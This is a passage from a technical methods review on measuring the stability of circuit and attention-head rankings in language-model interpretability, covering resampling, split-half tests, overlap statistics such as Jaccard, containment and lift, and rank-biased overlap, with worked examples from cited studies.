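1. Score every component on each of the *n* prompts, and store the scores separately for each prompt.
2. Draw *n* prompts at random with replacement. Some will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
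3. Average the stored scores over the drawn prompts, then rank and select the components exactly as in the original analysis.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 100 times, compare every pair of results, and count how often each component makes the selection.

The repeats take little compute, because the model only has to run in step 1. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) draws random subsamples in a similar way. Running the full method each time took about 1,007 seconds for 1,000 repeats, and storing the scores for each input reduced this to 2.4 seconds.

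Méloux and colleagues first examined how edge scores vary between individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of every edge on two tasks, the Mary-and-John task and one in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They conclude that an edge's importance is volatile rather than fixed.

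These figures describe the spread between single prompts, which is much larger than the error in an average. Over 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a standard deviation equal to the mean gives 10%. EAP therefore needs at least four times as many prompts for the same relative precision. But even a 5% error can matter when a method selects 20 of 32,491 edges, because many edges near the cutoff may have almost equal scores.

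Méloux and colleagues then tested how much whole circuits change. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, and varied the data by bootstrap resampling (100 datasets), using new datasets from the same general source, and paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
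|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
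| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small probably come from a circuit with a single edge, since the same method selected a single-edge circuit for this task in another experiment by Méloux and colleagues. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50, and every remaining bootstrap figure is below 0.8, the minimum they tentatively suggest. Many of the other circuits are also small, so changing a few edges can shift the index a lot. For a circuit of seven edges, replacing one edge lowers the index from 1 to 0.75, and replacing three lowers it to 0.40.

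### Why resampling gave less agreement than new data

Oddly, circuits from bootstrap samples agreed less than circuits from new datasets did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets also have sampling noise, so if they are the same size as the original, their circuits should vary at least as much.

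A bootstrap should slightly overstate the agreement between new datasets of the same size. Suppose two components have equal true scores. Two new datasets will rank them in opposite orders half the time. In a bootstrap, the original sample has already put one of them ahead by chance, and the resamples tend to keep that order because they are drawn from that sample. Under the normal approximation, two resamples rank the components in opposite orders only a third of the time.

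The simplest explanation is that the new datasets were larger than the one Méloux and colleagues resampled, but they don't give the size of either. Their other results also suggest that the conditions differed. For Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task, circuits on their own gave a different output from the full model 66% of the time in the bootstrap and 15% of the time with new datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference.

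The averages for new datasets and paraphrases also aren't directly comparable, because the paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement. On the five model–task combinations that all three tests share, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The bootstrap figures are still good evidence that these circuits were unstable on the datasets that were resampled, but they don't show that sampling noise matters more than a change of wording.

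The high figure for paraphrases also seems to conflict with the template groups that Wu and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for each prompt, whereas Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between templates.

### Changing the method on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the Mary-and-John task, they changed only how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts, from the median to the sum. The two circuits had six and seven edges and shared two, for a Jaccard index of 0.18. Changing the estimator as well left one shared edge and an index of 0.07. On the later-year task, changing both the combining method and the type of replacement activity gave an index of 0.09.

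The last figure is low partly because one circuit had 10 edges and the other 28. The index could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one. They shared three edges. The two circuits reproduced the model's output about equally well, with errors of 0.20 and 0.19, much as Kim's gene lists gave similar predictions with few genes in common. The Mary-and-John circuits both had errors of 0.69 and failed on most prompts, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

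The effect of the method also depends on the task and the type of component. For subject–verb agreement in the same model, switching between the median and the sum gave an index of 0.84. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) compared the rankings from a new method with those from weaker gradient-based methods, and found clear disagreement about MLP blocks but not about attention heads. To measure how much its ranking depends on the prompts, a team should therefore hold the method constant and test other defensible methods separately.

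### Splitting the data in half

Another way to measure stability is to divide the data at random into two halves, rank the components separately in each, and compare the rankings. The halves have no prompts in common, unlike two bootstrap samples. Related prompts, such as those from one template or one patient, should stay in the same half.

A single split can give a good result by chance, so researchers repeat the procedure many times with different splits. Published gene lists often came from a single split of the patients. *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer* reports that when researchers repeated the split, many of the published success rates were unusually high compared with those from other splits.

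*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) used split halves to check a ranking of the 1,600 attention heads in Qwen3-14B. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. It writes each code one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. To score a head, Saha Roy replaced its output with that output's average and measured, or estimated with gradients, how much the model's preference for the chosen character fell. The final score subtracts the head's effect at positions where the model isn't choosing a code.

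The heads have separate rankings for three kinds of choice: the first letter of a code, its later characters, and the character that separates it from a similar code mentioned earlier. Saha Roy split the 94 patients in half 200 times. A second version of the experiment gave the model a shorter list of candidate codes. The table shows median results. Spearman's rank correlation covers all 1,600 heads, and is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

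| Code list | Choice | Rank correlation | Top 8 shared | Top 40 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | First letter | 0.90 | 7 | 38 |
| Full | Later characters | 0.94 | 8 | 37 |
| Full | Between similar codes | 0.82 | 8 | 35 |
| Short | First letter | 0.81 | 8 | 37 |
| Short | Later characters | 0.79 | 8 | 38 |
| Short | Between similar codes | 0.63 | 8 | 36 |

Saha Roy's summary of these results gives an identical top 8 throughout and 36 to 37 shared heads in the top 40, which differs slightly from the table. The agreement is high either way, since two random sets of 40 heads would share only one on average.

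The gaps between scores explain much of the pattern. For the first letter on the full list, the top head scores 0.91 and the second 0.47, but the eighth and ninth both score about 0.21, so a median overlap of 7 rather than 8 is unsurprising. Most of the 1,600 heads score near zero, where the order is largely noise. This lowers the correlation over the whole ranking even when the top is stable.

Saha Roy also measured how much importance survives the change of data. Let *T*₁ and *T*₂ be the top-*k* sets from the two halves, and *I*₂(*i*) the score of head *i* in the second half. The share retained is

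$$R = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_1} I_2(i)}{\sum_{i \in T_2} I_2(i)}$$

In the invented example with heads A to H, the top three were A, B and C in run 1 and A, B and D in run 2, so the Jaccard index is only 0.5. But in run 2's scores, A, B and C add up to 1.55 and A, B and D to 1.58, so run 1's top three retain 98% of the importance of run 2's top three. C and D have nearly equal scores, so it matters little which of them a researcher picks.

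For the choice between similar codes, the top eight heads from one half of the patients retained 83% of the importance when Saha Roy selected them by the gradient estimate, and 100% when selected by exact effects. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the estimate rather than the change of patients.

### Why split halves can overstate agreement

A ranking from half the data is noisier than one from all of it, so in that respect split-half results understate the stability of the final ranking. But the two halves share the same source, prompt wording and code, so agreement between them can't show how much the ranking depends on any of these.

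Saha Roy's two experiments show roughly how much this matters. Both used the same patients' summaries, but the second had the shorter code list and newly generated answers. The two rankings shared 31 or 32 of their top 40 heads, compared with 35 to 38 between halves of one experiment, and their rank correlations were only 0.55 to 0.63. The head that ranked first for the opening letter with the full list dropped out of the top eight with the short one, a change that splitting the patients would never have revealed.

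Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference in a study of brain scans, *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*. They used a trained neural network to predict people's scores on cognitive tests, removed seven brain networks from its input one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal changed each person's prediction. Rankings from two halves of the same scan had an average correlation of about 0.95, compared with about 0.61 for scans from separate visits. Some of the drop may reflect real changes or differences in equipment, because the visits were a median of two years apart and the repeat scans did not get the same correction for differences between scanners. Rankings from different people's scans still had a correlation of about 0.47, so much of the agreement came from a pattern common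 to everyone.

The closest test of how well a ranking will hold up is to repeat the whole analysis on new data, collected as a second team would collect it, with new templates or from a new source.

### Attempts to make rankings more stable

Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by improving the estimator. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the altered and clean prompts and multiplies the result by the total change in an edge's activity. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), instead multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activity during that step:

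$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Here *a^k* is the activity after *k* of the *K* steps and *g^k* the gradient at that point. Suppose the activity rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and to 1.0 in the second, while the gradient is 2 and then 10. EAP-IG gives a score of 6, although most of the change happened while the gradient was low. CEAP gives 2.8.

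Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, and that EAP-IG may not. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They did this in four models on three tasks, treating each template separately. The circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped more than EAP-IG's or about as much. They attribute this to the better ordering of edges, which is plausible, but their theorem is about accuracy and doesn't imply that scores will vary less between samples.

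Anani and colleagues keep the estimator unchanged and discard components whose selection is unstable. For image classifiers, they start with 50 images of one class and make 1,000 subsamples, dropping each image with probability 0.6. They select a circuit from every subsample and include a component in the final circuit only if they can be confident that its selection rate exceeds 0.95.

This comes with a mathematical guarantee. Any one image appears in about 40% of the subsamples, so changing it can lower a component's share of the votes by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. In general, with a threshold of τ and a probability *p* of dropping each input, the majority survives up to

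$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements. The default settings for images give *r* = 1.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same within this limit, but they prove only that the majority stays on the same side. A component whose share fell to 0.55 would no longer reach 0.95, so repeating the procedure on the edited dataset could leave it out. On some language tasks they extended the limit to as many as 59 edits of a 100-prompt dataset by raising *p* to 0.99, which leaves an average of one prompt in each subsample.

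For one image classifier, the certified circuits were about half the size of the standard ones and identified their target class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for the standard circuits. They also did better on four sets of unusual or distorted images. When Anani and colleagues searched for the circuits again on those sets, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the standard ones did, but the comparison used the circuit sizes where the method had its largest advantage in accuracy.

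### What each seed covers

Anani and colleagues also report an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with 40 different seeds. The seeds determine which images each subsample drops, while the 50 images per class and the model's weights were the same in all runs. With 1,000 subsamples per run, the standard error of a vote share is at most 0.016, so the runs were bound to agree closely, and more subsamples would make them agree even more closely. The standard method has no random step, so it would score essentially 1 on this test however much its circuits depended on the choice of images.

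Reports of stability "across seeds" can therefore mean different things. Bali and colleagues varied the seed for model training, which changes all the weights. Paulo and Belrose varied the seed of an analysis tool, the sparse autoencoder. Wu and colleagues varied the data sample. High stability under one of these changes is no evidence of stability under the others.

Results vary even with every seed fixed, because the hardware doesn't repeat calculations exactly. When Saha Roy ran the same input through Qwen3-14B six times, the model's preference for its chosen token had a standard deviation of 0.046 logits. Saha Roy treats any head's effect below about 0.14 in a single measurement as indistinguishable from zero.

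### Stable rankings can be wrong

A measurement is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated, and it can be reliable without being correct. For example, ranking attention heads by layer and head number would give the same order every time, but it would not measure their importance.

In a more realistic case from Saha Roy's study, the original code for estimating importance mistakenly ignored any effect that a head had through later attention layers. On ten choices from one summary, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.36 with the exact effects of all 1,600 heads. Fixing the code raised the correlation to 0.84.

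The full-list ranking for the later characters of a code was produced by the faulty analysis code. It had the highest rank correlation in the split-half test, where the two halves shared all of the top 8 heads and 37 of the top 40. Saha Roy then ran the corrected analysis code on 50 summaries, measuring the leading heads exactly, and compared the new ranking with the old one from the same summaries. The two rankings shared only 5 of the top 8 heads and 30 of the top 40. Saha Roy argues that splitting the data changes a ranking by about as much, but the split-half results for this ranking show a much smaller change. Both halves had been processed with the same faulty code, so comparing them could not reveal the error.

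The faulty ranking still found heads that matter. Removing its top eight heads eliminated 78% of the model's preference for the character it chose, while removing eight random heads had almost no effect. Showing this required intervening on the model, and finding the fault required comparing the ranking with exact effects.

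## Counting shared components with top-k overlap

The simplest way to compare two rankings is to count the components that appear in the top *k* of both. A paper can report this count, *x*, directly, as a proportion of *k*, or as a Jaccard index. These give different numbers for the same result, so readers need to know which one a paper uses.

### Three numbers for one result

The Jaccard index divides the number of shared components by the number of distinct components in the two sets. Two sets of *k* have 2*k* members in total, but that total counts every shared component twice, so only 2*k* − *x* are distinct:

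$$J = \frac{x}{2k - x}$$

If two runs share 8 of their top 10 heads, the proportion is 0.80 and the Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67.

| Shared heads out of 10 | Proportion | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The Jaccard index *J* is lower than the proportion of shared components, which equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), unless the two sets are identical or have nothing in common. In Pandere and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, the two versions of Qwen-2.5-3B shared 28 of their top 50 edges, but the Jaccard index was 0.39. A reader who mistook that for the proportion would think most of the edges had changed.

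The index also moves in large steps when the sets are small. Pandere and colleagues report head overlaps from 0.67 to 0.82, a difference of one shared head. They had decided in advance to call any overlap above 0.6 high. With ten heads in each set, that requires at least eight shared heads, because seven gives 0.54.

### What two random sets would share

Suppose a model has *n* components and each of two runs picks *k* of them at random. A component in the first set has a *k*/*n* chance of also being in the second. The first set has *k* components, so the expected overlap is

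$$E[x] = k \times \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n}$$

In the invented example with eight heads, two random sets of four would share two heads on average, which is half of each set. Two random sets of ten would share an average of 0.69 heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and 0.15 in a model with 672 heads.

To find out how unusual a particular overlap is, hold the first set fixed and count the possible second sets that share exactly *x* components with it. There are $\binom{k}{x}$ ways to choose the shared components and $\binom{n-k}{k-x}$ ways to choose the others, out of $\binom{n}{k}$ possible sets:

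$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{k}{x}\binom{n-k}{k-x}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. The tail probability, or p-value, is the chance of sharing *x* or more components, which is the sum of these terms from *x* to *k*.

Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads. Pandere and colleagues scored each one by how strongly it moves the model between a false answer in the prompt and the fact the model learned in training. The base and instruction-tuned versions shared 8 of their top 10. There are about 4.84 × 10²¹ ways to choose ten heads from 672. A set that shares exactly eight with the base model's top ten contains eight of those ten (45 ways) and two of the other 662 (218,791 ways), which makes 9,845,595 sets. The probability is therefore

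$$\frac{9{,}845{,}595}{4.84 \times 10^{21}} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}$$

Including the sets that share nine or ten makes almost no difference, and Pandere and colleagues give the same figure. For another comparison in Llama that also found 8 of 10 shared, however, they give 1 × 10⁻¹⁸, which matches the probability of sharing nine or more. This mistake is easy to make because the usual software function returns the probability of exceeding a value, so finding the probability of *x* or more requires entering *x* − 1. Both figures are too small for the mistake to affect the conclusion here, but it could if the overlap were close to the chosen threshold.

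### Why statistical significance is a low bar

The same calculation for smaller overlaps shows how little agreement the test requires.

| Shared heads out of 10 | Jaccard index | Tail probability with 672 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.00000005 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Two shared heads are enough for a tail probability below 0.01, even though eight of the ten heads in each set differ. Few people would call that a replication. In the models that Pandere and colleagues studied, even a single shared edge would be significant at the usual 5% level. These models have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges, so two random sets of fifty would share at most 0.03 edges on average.

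The test is easy to pass because its null hypothesis is that the two rankings are completely unrelated, which is rarely plausible for two analyses of the same or closely related weights. It also treats every component as equally likely to score highly. If some layers always score higher than others, the test underestimates how often the rankings would agree by chance.

Circuits for quite different tasks can also pass the test. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for a range of tasks, from subject–verb agreement to recalling capital cities, in five language models. The median Jaccard index between two tasks was 0.11. Nearly all the overlaps were significantly above the hypergeometric baseline, but Hanna and colleagues rightly describe them as low. The edges common to every task mostly connected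 MLP blocks to one another, and every circuit included all the MLP blocks. So two circuits may share some edges simply because nearly every task uses them.

A more demanding comparison is with the repeat ceiling, the overlap between circuits found by repeating the same search on fresh data. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a repeated sequence of words. They searched separately for words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and for a mixture of all four, using three fresh samples of data each time. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.39, and circuits from different bands averaged 0.37. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model processes rare and common words through largely different edges.

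The circuits in this model contain about 2.8% of its edges, so random sets of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.014. An index of 0.37 is therefore about 26 times chance and 95% of the repeat ceiling. The comparison with the repeat ceiling is much more useful for judging whether the bands differ. Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of either an agreement or a difference. The gap between same-band and different-band pairs was significant in all five models, but it was never larger than 0.032.

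The test also assumes that an address means the same thing in both runs. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) applied it to the addresses of heads in separately trained video models. In one run, 16 of 448 heads met the study's criterion for specializing during training, and two random sets of that size would share 0.57 heads on average. One head changed a lot in that run, but the head at the same address did not do so across seeds. Because addresses are arbitrary after retraining, this is weak evidence about whether the other runs had a head with the same function.

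### Sets of different sizes

Some methods keep as many components as are needed to reproduce a behaviour, so two runs can return circuits of different sizes. For sets *A* and *B*, the overlap expected by chance is then |*A*||*B*|/*n*. The Jaccard index can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. In Hanna and colleagues' study, the subject–verb agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average, and the circuit for recalling an object's colour contained 3.00%. At those sizes, their Jaccard index could not exceed 0.24, even if the larger circuit included every edge of the smaller one.

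Containment gives the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger:

$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

It equals 1 whenever one set lies entirely inside the other. For sets of equal size it is the same as the proportion *x*/*k*.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, reports both measures for a method that trains a model to carry out a behaviour through fewer edges. Each round removes the lowest-scoring edges, then trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output through the edges that remain. If this harms accuracy or general language ability too much, the method undoes the cut and tries a smaller one. Senthil Kumar applied it to four tasks in eight models, repeating the added training with three seeds on the same original weights and data. The table gives the median over pairs of seeds.

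| Task | Containment | Jaccard index | Jaccard index as a multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.93 | 0.53 | 205 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.89 | 0.68 | 59 |
| Repeated tokens | 0.95 | 0.83 | 243 |
| Python documentation | 0.94 | 0.76 | 45 |

On the Mary-and-John task, a Jaccard index of 0.53 suggests that the seeds led to fairly different circuits, but a containment of 0.93 suggests the smaller circuits were mostly part of the larger ones. Both can be true if the method stopped at different sizes. With a containment of 0.93, two circuits of equal size would have a Jaccard index of 0.87, but this falls to about 0.53 if one is 1.7 times as large as the other. The sizes sometimes differed far more. In Llama-3.2-3B, the three circuits for this task had 8, 10 and 267 edges, so the smallest and largest could not have had a Jaccard index above 0.03.

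Containment has the opposite weakness, because a large set can contain much of another set by chance. On average, a random set of size |*B*| contains a share |*B*|/*n* of any smaller set. In GPT-2 small, the largest of Senthil Kumar's subject–verb circuits had 595 of the 2,041 edges, so it would contain about 29% of a random smaller circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that large circuits contained much of other tasks' circuits and small ones contained little, so their containment results mostly reflected size.

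A containment figure should therefore be reported with the sizes of both sets and the value expected by chance. Senthil Kumar gives the chance value when comparing the reduced circuits with larger ones found in the unmodified models. The larger circuits contained a median of 100% of the reduced circuits' edges, against 8% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the training concentrated the behaviour in edges that already ranked highly. The agreement between seeds is weaker evidence, because all three used the same starting weights and data. Senthil Kumar says this agreement shows only that the optimization is stable, and did not test other checkpoints, kinds of input or pruning methods.

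### Reporting overlap as a multiple of chance

The last column of the table seems to rank the tasks differently from the Jaccard index. Python documentation has the second-highest index but the lowest multiple of chance. Its circuits have a median of 497 edges, compared with 38 for the Mary-and-John task, so random circuits of the same size would share more.

Lift is the observed overlap divided by the overlap expected by chance. For two sets of *k*, it can't exceed *n*/*k*, the value for identical sets. Small sets in large models can therefore reach a very high lift with modest agreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the heads that matter for lying with those that matter for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Two of its models illustrate the problem.

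| Model | Heads | *k* | Shared | Proportion | Lift | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 208 | 15 | 13 | 0.87 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 72 | 48 | 0.67 | 47.4 | 71.1 |

The overlap in Qwen is four times as far above chance as the overlap in Gemma, but Gemma shares a larger proportion of its top heads. In this study, *k* is close to the square root of the number of heads, so the overlap expected by chance is about one head in every model. The lift, which is the observed overlap divided by the expected overlap, therefore roughly equals the number of shared heads.

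Lift also depends on the measure. In Llama-3.2-3B, the two runs shared 8 of their top 10 heads, which is 54 times the count expected by chance. The Jaccard index for the same result is 0.67, about 85 times the average of 0.0079 for two random sets of ten heads. A paper that reports only "54 times chance" or "85 times chance" omits the most important fact, that the runs disagreed about two heads in ten. Chance-corrected coefficients partly solve this by showing where the result falls between chance and perfect agreement.

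### More than two runs

With three or more runs, researchers can average the overlap across all pairs of runs, count how many runs selected each component, or list the components that every run selected, called the core. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) lists the sets of eight, seven and six heads that its method selected with three seeds in an experiment with a random element. Each pair of numbers below gives a head's layer and its index within that layer.

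| Heads | Selected in |
|---|---|
| (10, 2), (14, 7), (15, 10), (17, 3), (19, 14) | 3 of 3 runs |
| (12, 14), (19, 6) | 2 of 3 runs |
| (16, 1), (16, 14) | 1 of 3 runs |

The Jaccard indices for the three pairs are 0.67, 0.56 and 0.86, and average 0.69. The core has five heads. The smallest set lies entirely inside the seven-head set, which can't be determined from their Jaccard index of 0.86 alone. The paper notes that the minimum of 0.56 was computed without two of the five seeds. Adding them could lower the minimum or shrink the core, but could not increase either.

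The average overlap and the core can tell different stories. If *f_i* of *R* runs select component *i*, the average number of components that two runs share is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\sum_i f_i (f_i - 1)}{R(R-1)}$$

Suppose three runs each select four heads. In one case they select ABCD, ABEF and ABGH. In another they select ABCD, ABEF and CDEF. In both cases every pair of runs shares two heads, so the average Jaccard index is 0.33. But the first case has a core of two heads, A and B, that all three runs select, while the second has no core.

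*SCTA* (2026), which describes an AI system for choosing genes to study, argues for reporting both because an average can look reasonable while the shortlist keeps changing, and the shortlist determines which genes a biologist tests. In one disease, four genes appeared in all six runs of the full system, and two more appeared in four of the six. A researcher choosing heads to inspect or edit also needs a list of specific candidates.

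A core can only stay the same or shrink as a team adds runs. If *R* runs each choose *k* of *n* components at random, the expected size of the core is

$$n\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^R = \frac{k^R}{n^{R-1}}$$

If each run picked ten of 672 heads at random, the core (the heads selected in every run) would contain an average of 0.15 heads for two runs, 0.0022 for three and 0.00003 for four. The core also shrinks with more runs when the heads are important. Suppose a model has ten important heads and each has an independent 90% chance of selection in each run. On average, the core will include 8.1 of them after two runs, 5.9 after five and only 1.2 after twenty. A core from three runs therefore can't be compared directly with a core from twenty.

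*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) defines the persistent core as the heads that stay in the top *k* whether the prompt contains one, two, four or ten worked examples. For the top five heads in its Gemma model, it gives a random overlap of 0.12 heads, which is *k*²/*n*, the expected overlap between two lists. For four independent lists, the expected core would be about 0.00007 heads, so the paper's figure for chance overlap is far too high.

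Even so, exceeding the smaller number would not prove much, because the four lists come from one model doing one task and nobody would expect them to be independent. The same is true of the top-five lists from the three fine-tuned copies in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. Those lists had three heads in common, compared with 0.0009 expected by chance.

Requiring a component to appear in every run can be too strict, because one unlucky sample is enough to exclude it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, sorts edges by whether they appear in more than 90% of runs, 50–90%, or fewer than 50%. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats an analysis with 25 settings. Only 2.5% of edges appeared in all 25, while 73% appeared in fewer than half. The edges that appeared in all 25 had about 70 times the average influence of those that appeared only once. But how often an edge was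 selected correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of ablating it, so selection frequency is at best a rough guide to importance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a strict core can leave out edges that the behaviour needs. Their strict core, the edges that appeared in all five conditions (the four frequency bands and the mixture), was fairly stable. Of these edges, 57–82% also appeared in all three data samples, compared with 1–2% of edges found in only one condition. But the strict core on its own recovered only 14–71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Adding the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest.

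Averaging over pairs of runs can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. Twenty runs give 190 pairs, but each run appears in 19 of them, so one unusual run affects many of the values. A standard error that treats the pairs as 190 independent results will be much too small. Researchers can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs rather than pairs.

### What the count leaves out

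Top-*k* overlap ignores the order of components within the top *k*. In the invented example, heads A and B swap places between the runs, but the top-2 overlap is still perfect.

Top-k overlap also ignores the size of the scores. A head that accounts for half of an effect counts the same as one that barely made the list. If researchers rank by absolute value, a component can count as shared even when it supports the behaviour in one run and works against it in the other. Pandere and colleagues checked for this in their top fifty edges. Among edges that made the list in either version of a model, the sign agreed for 61 of 62 in Llama and 65 of 72 in Qwen.

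Top-10 overlap counts a component as missing whether it drops from rank 10 to rank 11 or to rank 600. Two comparisons can therefore both find 8 of 10 heads shared, even if the missing heads rank just below the cutoff in one and near the bottom in the other. One extra line giving the missing heads' ranks and scores in the other run distinguishes these cases. When scores are tied at the cutoff, the count can also depend on an arbitrary choice of how to break the ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found high overlap between the top ten heads of two models when a fixed rule broke the ties, and much lower overlap when they broke the ties at random.

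## Comparing whole rankings with rank-biased overlap

Top-*k* overlap depends on a single cutoff and ignores the order of the components on either side of it. Statistics that use the whole ranking avoid both problems. The best known are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, but they work poorly for attention heads because they give disagreement at the bottom of the ranking as much weight as disagreement at the top.

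### Why ordinary rank correlations mislead

Spearman's correlation measures how far components move. If component *i* moves by *d_i* places between two rankings of *n* components, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs. With *C* pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and *D* pairs that they put in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

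Both equal 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for unrelated ones.

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs. Suppose two runs put the same 14 heads at the top, in the same order, and the other 130 heads all score so close to zero that their order is random. Then 8,385 of the pairs (81%) consist of two unimportant heads, and on average the two runs put half of these pairs in the same order. Kendall's correlation averages only 0.19 and Spearman's 0.26. A reader would take either number to mean that the ranking had hardly replicated, although the runs agree perfectly on the 14 important heads.

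Something similar happens with real scores. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ranked the heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, once by exact patching and once by a gradient estimate. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.57 but shared 19 of their top 20 heads. In Pythia-410M the correlation was 0.35, yet the estimate scored perfectly on a measure of how well it recovered the top five. Each result compares two scoring methods on one model, but near-zero heads affect comparisons between two runs in the same way, as they did in Saha Roy's split-half tests.

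A high correlation over whole rankings can also hide disagreement at the top. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compared two ways of scoring how closely the output of one head in GPT-2 small matches what a later head reads. Over all 9,504 pairs of heads, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.885. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, it was −0.251. Some of that drop comes from the selection, because a pair can qualify on one score without being high on the other. But the two methods also put substantially different pairs at the top.

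One remedy is to give the top of the ranking more weight in Kendall's correlation. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, used this to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on medical text. They scored each head and MLP block by how accurate the model's answers would be if that component alone decided them. The weighted correlation between the two models was 0.72 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.76) for choosing the definition of a medical term and 0.59 (0.47 to 0.65) for judging whether a word was jargon. The intervals come from resampling the components rather than the prompts, so they don't show how much the rankings would change with new prompts.

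Weighted correlations still need both rankings to contain the same items. This is a problem when a paper lists only its top 20 heads, because another paper's top 20 will usually include some different ones.

### The reader who may stop at any depth

*A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. RBO is a weighted average of the top-*k* overlap at every depth *k*, with the most weight on the smallest depths.

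Let *X_d* be the number of components that appear in the top *d* of both rankings. The agreement at depth *d* is *A_d* = *X_d*/*d*, the same proportion that the previous section used for top-*k* sets. RBO is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

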